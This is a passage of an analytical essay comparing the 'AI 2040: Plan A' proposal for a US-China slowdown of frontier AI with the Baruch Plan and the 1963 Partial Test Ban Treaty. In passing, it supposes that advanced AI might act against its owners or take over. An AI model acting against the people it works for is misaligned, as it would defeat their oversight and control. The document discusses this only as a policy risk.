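The countries allow new training only under what the scenario calls total research transparency. Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but keep the finished models' weights secret, partly because a covert project could use them. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing. America and China raise the permitted level of capability together, then stop in the mid-2030s at AI roughly equal to the best human experts, while researchers work on alignment.

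Publication makes dangerous methods easier to spot and lets dozens of companies reach the frontier. It is also the main reason the agreement appeals to Beijing, since a leading company keeps its lead through secrecy.

Many readers disliked the monitoring more than the treaty. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if nearly all work passes through AI, governments with physical access to the AI have access to nearly everything. According to the essay, the plan limits consumer services that keep no records to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) worldwide, compared with 100 billion for services that do. A co-author of the scenario replied in the comments that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, with fewer AI companies in fewer countries, and that the plan would still work with far more private use. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander repeats a Washington insider's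 complaint that Silicon Valley treats ordinary regulation as something only a world dictatorship could enforce.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Factories keep making chips during the decade of slow progress, so if the deal broke down, countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without a deal. Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement, which would return everyone to roughly their 2029 position.

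In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces will move to seize the Chinese sites, and China will destroy its chips before they can. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. The host countries receive payments, jobs and a share of the new economy, though a Mongolian government may want something else from two nuclear powers.

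Friedman doubts that this would be stable. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can still strike back after being attacked, whereas these data centres are valuable hostages that a government might rush to seize or wreck during a false alarm. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that no instrument can detect when AI has become dangerous, as radar can detect missiles in the air, so a panel of experts who disagree with each other would have to decide. Either country might also use the threat for unrelated purposes, especially if its economy depended less on AI than its rival's did.

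The reset would also be limited because companies would have spent years publishing their research, and nobody can make the other side forget what it has already read. Kokotajlo acknowledges that some of the progress might not be reversible.

### Why the deal has a deadline

Alexander thinks the greatest danger in going slowly is that the agreement will fall apart, and cites the record of arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Alexander also says the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. It took effect in January 2016, and The Irish Times (2026) dates Donald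 Trump's withdrawal to 2018. Alexander concludes that the parties should get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two.

Those two precedents alone aren't enough to derive that figure, because one lasted more than ten times as long as the other. The hidden chips are the tighter constraint, since a covert project might succeed after about a decade. Better chips and algorithms are a looser constraint. Once a computer of the size a university might own can train a dangerous model, inspectors will have too many places to check, and Alexander expects this to happen within a few decades.

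A quarrel over Ukraine helped to end one of the two earlier agreements, and a new president ended the other, the Iran deal. Neither cause had much to do with how quickly the parties were using their time. The Iran deal was easier to abandon because it was a political commitment rather than a ratified treaty. An agreement made in 2029 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections before superintelligence arrived in 2040. Finishing early would leave fewer chances for the agreement to fail, but a treaty that bound the next president would also help.

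The AI Futures Project has put numbers on these risks, and accounts of them differ slightly.

| Estimate | Figure | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A happens, according to individual authors | 3 to 15% | Friedman |
| Plan A "or something like it" happens | 5 to 20% | Rodriguez and Cox |
| The agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years | about 48% | Friedman |
| Total catastrophe even if the world adopts Plan A | about 15% | Rodriguez and Cox |

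The first two ranges may differ because the second also covers similar plans. All four figures are judgements by a small group, not frequencies from past treaties. The 48% figure gives the agreement slightly less than an even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040 in good condition, which would mean a risk of a little over 6% a year if spread evenly. The story therefore shows one of the better outcomes even among worlds that adopt the plan. If both estimates are about right, most of the bad outcomes would still stop short of total catastrophe, and the destruction of compute is meant to limit the damage from a breakdown.

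The deadline is also less firm than the argument for it implies. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment. Kokotajlo is not sure a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research. If it wasn't, the parties would have to choose between a weakening treaty and an AI they did not trust.

### Settling disputes

The two governments can see almost everything and destroy a great deal, but the agreement gives them very few measures between watching and destroying. *Is it Actually a Deal?* illustrates this with an episode from the scenario's 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI model keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban because they judge a model's safety by studying it before release, and this one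 would change afterwards. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi accepts a ban on the condition that America does the same. In general, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

The critic argued that agreements exist to replace this sort of contest with something narrower, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system was meant to do. The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better structure, and thought even the loose version a significant improvement on the status quo. The critic answered that the looseness might prevent anyone from signing, because to avoid the vaguer risk of an AI takeover, a government would have to accept the definite risk that its rival might wreck its economy.

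The critic has the stronger argument. Governments have to accept a loose agreement before it can take effect, even if it may well be better than none once in force. The challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention provide at least one set step before an agreement breaks down, and Plan A could borrow them for suspected cheating. Disagreements about what to ban are harder to settle, because with two main parties any tie-breaking rule will favour one of them.

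### Who thinks they are losing

Beijing's consent depends heavily on fear of defeat, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders will feel it. The paper puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and lists industries where China is ahead, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and drones. The American lead might shrink or not be enough for dominance, and even if it were enough, Chinese leaders might not notice in time. A rising power would need a lot of persuading to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

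The reply concedes that if China caught up, or didn't see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would consent would be much weaker. It adds that America would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually does. So at least one side would want an agreement, but not necessarily both. Near-equality might work better, if each government feared losing.

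Friedman also objects to how the scenario portrays Chinese leaders' thinking. Its supporting material suggests that the Chinese Communist Party does not yet appreciate how important advanced AI will be and will change its mind when it does. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international system that exposes their research and limits their armed forces.

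### The price for Washington

Friedman objects to the bargain itself. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving it access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can verify that a country is complying with a deal but can't make it satisfied with the terms.

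Kokotajlo partly answers this by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, too, the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks the leading power has stronger reasons to do so with AI. A country's own warheads are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, and a president can hardly use them to become dictator. But advanced AI might act against its owners, and whoever controlled it might no longer need to win elections. Americans would therefore gain something from the limits on their own companies and government.

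This explains why a voter might accept the sacrifices the agreement requires. It is less persuasive to a president or chief executive who expects to be the one in control, and "AI 2040: Plan A" expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

### Political will

The supplements explain how to count chips and inspect data centres, but Friedman argues that seeing the agreement as mostly designed confuses technical clarity with political feasibility. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls government spending, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Plan A assumes that each country also has the other's strengths. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also want something in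 return for helping to control the chip supply.

Alexander defends the plan by arguing that large political changes happen in crises and that people with a plausible plan ready shape them. That is a good reason to work on verification now, but it doesn't show that the crisis will produce agreement, and judging by the team's own odds, it probably won't. Friedman would start with hotlines, joint tests for particular dangers and inspections of a few civilian data centres, and treat something like Plan A as a distant end point.

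The team has since moved somewhat in that direction. In the July interview, Kokotajlo said that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argued that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which largely follows it. Washington could begin without a treaty, and Beijing could see the rules working before deciding whether to accept them.

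Dean and Larsen (2026), who both helped write *AI 2040*, have worked out part of that first stage in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under their November proposal, companies would log everything their chips do and publish the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They say that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%. Such audits could also give Washington and Beijing something to negotiate about. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) have begun to examine what the two governments could verify together, drawing on their past cooperation.

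## The Baruch Plan and the failure to control atomic energy, 1945 to 1949

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if the rest of the world would accept international control of atomic energy. This is the closest real match to the sudden, comprehensive treaties of the AI scenarios, because the proposed system was sweeping and the leading power offered it only ten months after the public first heard of the bomb. Most of the governments that considered the plan were in favour, but the Soviet Union did not support it and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

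### From Hiroshima to the United Nations

A few scientists, including the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, foresaw a nuclear arms race. In 1944, Bohr warned President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but the president mostly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. Secrecy kept nearly everyone else from considering the problem until American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later.

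On 15 November Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, joined the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, in calling for international control and proposing a UN commission to design it. They acknowledged in their declaration that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers backed the commission at a meeting in Moscow in December, and the UN General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946. The interval between recognition of the danger and the first formal proposal was 14 weeks, if measured from Hiroshima to the November declaration. For chemical weapons it was 18 years, if the British draft of 1933 counts as the first proposal.

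Meanwhile the American government needed a policy, so on 7 January Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which handed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, and their leading thinker was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. On 16 March, less than ten weeks after Byrnes set up the committee, the consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

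### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

The consultants assumed that inspection would not be enough if every country ran its own atomic industry. They proposed taking the dangerous parts of the industry away from governments and giving them to a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority.

Under the March plan, the Authority would begin by owning and running the uranium and thorium mines and refineries. All known nuclear fuel came from these two elements, so by controlling the world's supply the Authority could deny fuel to a secret project. It would also take over the plants that made material for bombs, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and operate its own reactors and laboratories. It would study atomic explosives as well, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a new way of making a bomb.

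National governments and companies could use atomic energy for power, medicine and most research, under licence and inspection by the Authority. Only the Authority could lawfully run a plutonium plant, which made inspection easier because an inspector who found anyone else running one would not have to establish its purpose. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of the American speech to the UN commission, calls such a plant "an unambiguous danger signal".

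The consultants also planned for a breakdown. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants of their own. According to the American speech, a government would need 12 months after such a seizure to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. The system therefore gave other countries perhaps a year to respond. *AI 2040* also addresses what happens on the day a deal collapses, though it relies on countries destroying data centres.

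Oppenheimer suggested "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that the fuel would still produce power but would not explode. If this had worked, the Authority could have leased fuel to any country with little risk. The consultants conceded that a determined government could remove the additive with enough effort, and other scientists soon criticised them for relying on the idea. Denaturing never became a dependable safeguard, so the separation of safe from dangerous uses, on which the whole design depended, was weaker than it looked.

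### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch told colleagues he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He brought in friends who knew little about atomic matters and revised the plan before presenting it on 14 June.

Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. He wanted the treaty to list offences, such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and to fix the penalties in advance. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic treaty. He also wanted to let private companies do much of the mining and refining under the Authority's supervision,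 though the Authority would still manage the dangerous plants.

Baruch put the American concessions near the end of the process. Governments would first agree on a treaty and ratify it, in America's case through what he called "our constitutional processes". The Authority would then organise itself and survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would wait until the controls were working and the penalties were in place before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had, and gave the Authority its full knowledge of how to build them.

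Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought the order of steps in Baruch's plan was unfair. He argued that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, because Americans knew little about its scientific progress or its uranium. The plan required the Soviet Union to reveal both at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave after the survey having given up very little.

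The process would also have been slow. In August, Baruch's team met American military representatives. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, estimated that the stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946). Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had never definitely promised to destroy its bombs, only to dispose of them under the treaty. General Kenney wanted to keep a stockpile in trust for the United Nations.

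### Gromyko's plan

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented an alternative that reversed the order of steps. Countries would sign a convention promising not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months. The three months ran from signature according to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), but from entry into force according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Either way, America would disarm before an international inspector had visited anywhere.

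Gromyko also proposed two committees. One would organise the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would consider policing, sanctions and other ways to prevent harmful uses. His proposal would have given Soviet scientists much of what they wanted to know while leaving the method of control to be settled later.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
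|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A treaty, a new Authority and a survey of uranium and thorium | A ban on using, making or keeping atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once controls and penalties are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Atomic industry | The Authority manages dangerous plants and licenses or inspects the rest | No international control of raw materials |
| Checking | The Authority's own management, backed by inspection | Left for a committee to work out |
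| Punishment | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no great-power veto | National laws, with the Security Council's veto intact |

In a telegram of 26 June, Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and an attempt to hide the basic issue, which was inspection (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). Gromyko defended himself at a private meeting at the end of July. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

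The fate of the Geneva Protocol, another ban without inspection, weakened the Soviet case. Baruch's speech had referred to earlier failures of "simple renunciation", and the Dutch delegate later gave the commission a list of broken agreements.

### Ten votes and no treaty

On 19 June 1946, before anyone had examined the details, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in support of the American approach. The commission then held 82 meetings over 28 weeks, by Time's count. On 30 December, ten of its 12 members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

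The commission had approved only an 85-page report recommending that governments negotiate a treaty, and sent it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Yet when Baruch resigned a few days later, Truman wrote to congratulate him on a proposal "accepted by a vote of ten to nothing". In March 1947 the Security Council asked for another report. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although delegates continued a token debate into 1948. The Spectator (1949) reported that the commission decided at the end of July 1949 to suspend its meetings. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about a month later.

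Like the League of Nations' disarmament conference, the plan therefore has no time to signature and no date of entry into force.

### Stalin's decision and the American monopoly

The simplest explanation for the failure is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, three months before the first joint proposal for international control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, similarly argues that although both men followed the UN talks closely, they did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

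The cables show that, surprisingly, the Soviet government moved towards the American position on inspection in the autumn of 1946, at least in words. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet case was weak because the government seemed to oppose any verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. The Soviet bomb programme continued throughout. The shift may have been a real concession, but its timing suggests that Stalin was trying to win the argument in public.

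American leaders thought they had plenty of time. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to make a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised American wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was much closer than his, since the first Soviet test came almost five years after their warning. Groves based his estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that America and its partners controlled 97% of world output. Because the effort was secret, few people could question the conclusions he drew from it. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

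The United States also had far fewer bombs than most officials supposed. A January 1946 war plan called for 196, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. American leaders still had some reason to keep them, because they were sending their soldiers home while large Soviet forces stayed in Europe, and the bomb seemed to make up the difference. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman refused to "throw away our gun" before he was sure that others could not arm. The United States led in atomic weapons and the Soviet Union in conventional forces, so a limit on atomic bombs alone would have favoured Moscow, while a freeze on atomic research would have favoured Washington. In *AI 2027*, American officials reject a treaty for much the same reason as Truman's advisers did, because they expect their lead to last.

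### Inspection, secrecy and spies

Baruch's plan needed inspectors who could go almost anywhere. At the August meeting, Groves said it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside one of America's larger industrial plants. If so, inspectors would have to enter ordinary factories across the Soviet Union as well as known atomic sites. Turner was willing to open American industry on the same terms, and his main worry was trade secrets.

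Stalin had more to fear from inspectors than the loss of trade secrets, because a list of Soviet atomic sites could also be used to plan an attack. The danger was real, since several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. This is a severe form of the transparency-security trade-off, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied Washington without looking to Moscow like a threat to its existence. A promise not to attack would hardly have helped, since the inspectors would still have known where the sites were.

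Espionage hurt the prospects for international control, though historians disagree about how much. In February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets in North America, and support for control fell among both officials and the public. The historian Katherine Sibley argues that Soviet spying undermined American trust, while Gregg Herken doubts that it had much effect on policy. The timing gives Herken some support, since Oppenheimer's group finished its report a month after the scandal and Truman still sent a plan to the United Nations. Americans had also been reluctant to share atomic information before the scandal. In September 1945, about 70% of those surveyed opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought other countries would soon build one.

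### The quarrel over the veto

By December the public argument was mostly about the veto. Kihss (*1946*, 1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, described it as the only major difference left. Gromyko had by then accepted that the inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he said that removing the veto over punishment would violate the UN Charter.

This clause was probably not worth the fight. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they thought necessary, including by going to war, regardless of what the Security Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. But Baruch had told the American public that this clause on the veto was essential, so he could not easily retreat. Moscow also had reason to hold firm, because it could expect to lose most votes in any UN body, and the ten-to-nothing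 result can only have confirmed this.

The two governments also remained far apart on the order of steps. On the morning of the vote, Gromyko again demanded an early ban on atomic weapons, while the Americans still insisted that a ban be part of a complete system of control. This disagreement would have remained even if Baruch had dropped the veto clause. If the American stages had begun in August 1946 and taken the five years that Groves thought necessary, the United States might still have had bombs in August 1951, two years after Soviet scientists produced their own. Nobody in Moscow knew these dates in 1946, but *Pravda*, the party newspaper, asked why the Americans should continue making bombs through most of the process. Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether to stop production at once, according to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, but production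 continued.

### How much was Baruch's fault?

Baruch is easy to blame. He knew little about the subject, made the plan harsher, and picked a public fight over a clause of little practical value. Herken calls his revisions hawkish, and another historian, Shane Maddock, suggests that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report had most of the same difficulties, however. It too left the transfer of American bombs until the end, and it set no date for America to stop making them. It did not specify whether the Authority should destroy the bombs or keep them. Oppenheimer did not expect Moscow to accept it readily. On 5 April, more than two months before Baruch's speech, he told Baruch's team that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system", according to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He still wanted to make an honourable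 offer and find out whether the Soviet leaders had the will to cooperate. Baruch's changes made the offer less attractive, but the earlier version would probably have failed as well.

The charge of insincerity is partly fair. In August, John Hancock, one of Baruch's closest colleagues, said the delegation had no intention of compromising on basic principles. Groves wanted the United States to look so patient and reasonable in the negotiations that, if the Russians refused, the world would support whatever it did next. But the same men argued about how to destroy the bombs and who should decide when the conditions for doing so had been met. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's advisers, accepted that every stage would carry some risk and wanted to balance the risks between the two sides. They probably wouldn't have put so much effort into these details if the plan were only propaganda.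 Baruch's team seem to have been willing to accept their own terms, but also comfortable with a refusal because it would leave America with the only bombs.

Historians generally think that Stalin's government did not expect Washington to accept Gromyko's plan. The plan gave Moscow a chance to embarrass the United States and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

### Could any version have succeeded?

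Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. They think better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. Success would have required much larger differences, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, parity in both atomic and conventional forces, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

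Other historians think individual leaders mattered more. Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards America. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves think Roosevelt would probably have handled the negotiations differently from Truman, though this does not mean he would have been more generous. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

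Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case cannot settle this. Their verdict is convincing for a complete system in which America disarmed and inspectors could travel freely in the Soviet Union. It is less certain for a smaller bargain, because the two governments hardly explored one. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, urged Truman to approach Moscow directly (*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, 1945). He proposed a pact in which the Soviet Union would refrain from developing atomic weapons, while America and Britain shared the peaceful uses and promised not to use the bomb. The odds were poor, since he had not worked out any safeguards and Stalin's programme was already under way.

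By August 1946 Baruch's team had stopped looking for a more limited agreement. Groves said that the alternative to a unanimous agreement was "nothing at all". Eberstadt opposed considering another plan because people might think the Americans had deliberately made an unacceptable offer and really wanted an atomic alliance against Russia. Their caution is understandable, but it meant the talks could produce only a very large agreement or none. The inspectors who later visited civilian reactors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a far narrower task than the Authority Baruch proposed.

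### A year of rapid agreement

The Delhi Accords, in Jackson Wagner's contest entry, closely resemble Baruch's plan. Both put a dangerous technology under an international body and control its raw materials. The superpowers adopt the Accords two years after a scare. The events of 1946 make some of this more believable. Between 7 January, when Byrnes appointed his committee, and 30 December, American officials drafted a radical plan, their government adopted it as policy, and ten countries voted for its principles. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the early enthusiasm partly to the war, which had persuaded many people that ordinary politics had failed, and partly to the bomb's visible effect on two cities. A scenario that opens with a one-day military panic relies on a weaker shock.

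That year of support did not make Soviet agreement more likely. None of the nine governments that voted with Washington had a bomb, and most could support the plan while giving up little. The Soviet Union would have had to stop a weapons programme and open its territory while the United States remained armed for years, and its abstention was enough to defeat the plan.

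## The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the 1963 test ban

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals, and in August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The crisis and these agreements are the best-known example of a scare followed by an agreement, and the Delhi Accords in Jackson Wagner's contest entry follow the same pattern. But governments had been negotiating about tests since 1955, and a week before President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles, he thought a treaty much like the final one was close.

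### Fallout and the first proposals

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about eight million tons of TNT, but the actual figure was about 15 million. Radioactive dust, or fallout, spread for hundreds of miles. It sickened the people of another atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one crew member died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a military analysis from May 1954 that found dangerous contamination over about 5,000 square miles.

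A month after Bravo, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests. The Soviet Union made the first formal proposal on 10 May 1955, as part of a plan for general disarmament, and suggested a separate test ban later that year. For about three years the Western powers refused to stop testing without progress on other limits, such as a halt to producing bomb material. Between 1953 and 1958 the American, Soviet and British governments carried out 231 atmospheric tests.

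President Dwight Eisenhower liked the idea of a halt to nuclear testing, partly because the tests were hurting America's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he complained to his advisers in May 1954. But his Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. At the end of March 1958, Moscow announced that it was stopping its tests, and Washington had to respond.

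### The Geneva experts and an unwritten truce

Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to first ask scientists whether a test ban could be verified. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 and proposed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They estimated that the network could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious event required an on-site inspection.

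On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year. All three nuclear powers hurried through final tests, formal negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet series ended on 3 November. In the moratorium that followed, each government announced its own restraint and set its own conditions, without a treaty or inspections, so the arrangement was even cruder than the first halt in *AI 2040*. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it did not resume testing. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

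During the moratorium, the negotiators had come close to a treaty. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on the outline of a ban on all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. The leaders still had to settle the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared. International crises had set the test ban back twice before Cuba.

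Two draft test ban treaties from before the missile crisis were still available after it. The Americans and British proposed a full ban with international verification on 18 April 1961, according to HistoryCentral. On 27 August 1962 they added a shorter draft that covered only the atmosphere, outer space and the sea.

### Earthquakes, inspectors and spies

Tests in those three environments were fairly easy to monitor from abroad, because they release debris that drifts across borders or signals that travel a long way. An underground explosion may give distant observers little more than a tremor on a seismometer, and they then have to decide whether a bomb or an earthquake caused it. One clue is how the ground first moves, because an explosion pushes outward on all sides, while a slipping fault pushes outward in some directions and pulls inward in others. If the signal is weak and the station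 is thousands of kilometres away, that first movement can be lost in background noise. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, so analysts have many more tremors to explain if a ban covers smaller bombs.

After a series of underground tests in late 1958, U.S. Air Force analysts reported that earthquakes would be harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought, and that many more of them resembled small explosions. When Washington presented these findings in January 1959, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected Moscow to see them as a "breach of faith". The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet officials rightly challenged the figures, but Burr and Montford explain that the American work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Secrecy had also kept a bad estimate from being corrected in 1945,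 when General Groves predicted a long atomic monopoly.

The physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, added that a government could muffle an underground explosion to weaken its signal. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors to look for drilling or radioactive debris. It usually asked for 20 visits a year, reasoning that this would cover 20% of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events. If five of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would give them about a two in three chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven visits the chance would be about three in ten, and with three visits about one in seven. The real odds would have been better, because intelligence reports could help inspectors choose. Several officials thought that even modest odds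 would deter cheating, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that nobody could evade.

Moscow's basic position was that inspectors were unnecessary because other countries would notice any test anyway. Khrushchev also told the British ambassador that Western governments wanted inspections in order to "introduce spies into USSR". He had some reason to think so, since Eisenhower had said in 1959 that inspection would usefully place "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union, and the U-2 flights showed how much Washington wanted to see. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he also objected because inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". The transparency-security trade-off was milder here than in 1946, because the inspectors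 would have visited a few small areas rather than all of Soviet industry.

The two sides narrowed several disputes. Moscow dropped its initial demand for a veto over inspections, and the West agreed that each country could run the monitoring posts on its own soil. They had more difficulty agreeing on how many inspections to allow each year.

| Date | Western request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
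| Before late 1961 | About 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 to autumn 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | None, with underground tests left out | None |

Kennedy was privately willing to accept six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. Khrushchev never agreed to more than three.

### Letters before and after Cuba

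In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, dated 28 September 1962, Khrushchev (1962) offered two options for a test ban. He preferred a complete ban, checked by each country's own instruments and by two or three unmanned seismic stations ("black boxes") on the territory of each nuclear power. Failing that, he would sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, if all the nuclear powers also stopped underground tests for, say, five years while they negotiated. He wrote that he could not accept a partial ban if the Americans went on testing underground, because he would then have to keep testing too, in the atmosphere.

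Kennedy replied on 8 October in a *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He said he would not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the underground talks failed. But he thought the two governments were "within striking distance" of a ban in the three environments, and he hoped to have it by 1 January 1963.

Eight days later, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He ordered a naval blockade, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Khrushchev's letter settling the crisis also said he wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons and general disarmament. Kennedy replied the same day that "as we step back from danger" they might make real progress, and he gave priority to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on this exchange contains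 the best direct evidence that the crisis turned both men towards an agreement.

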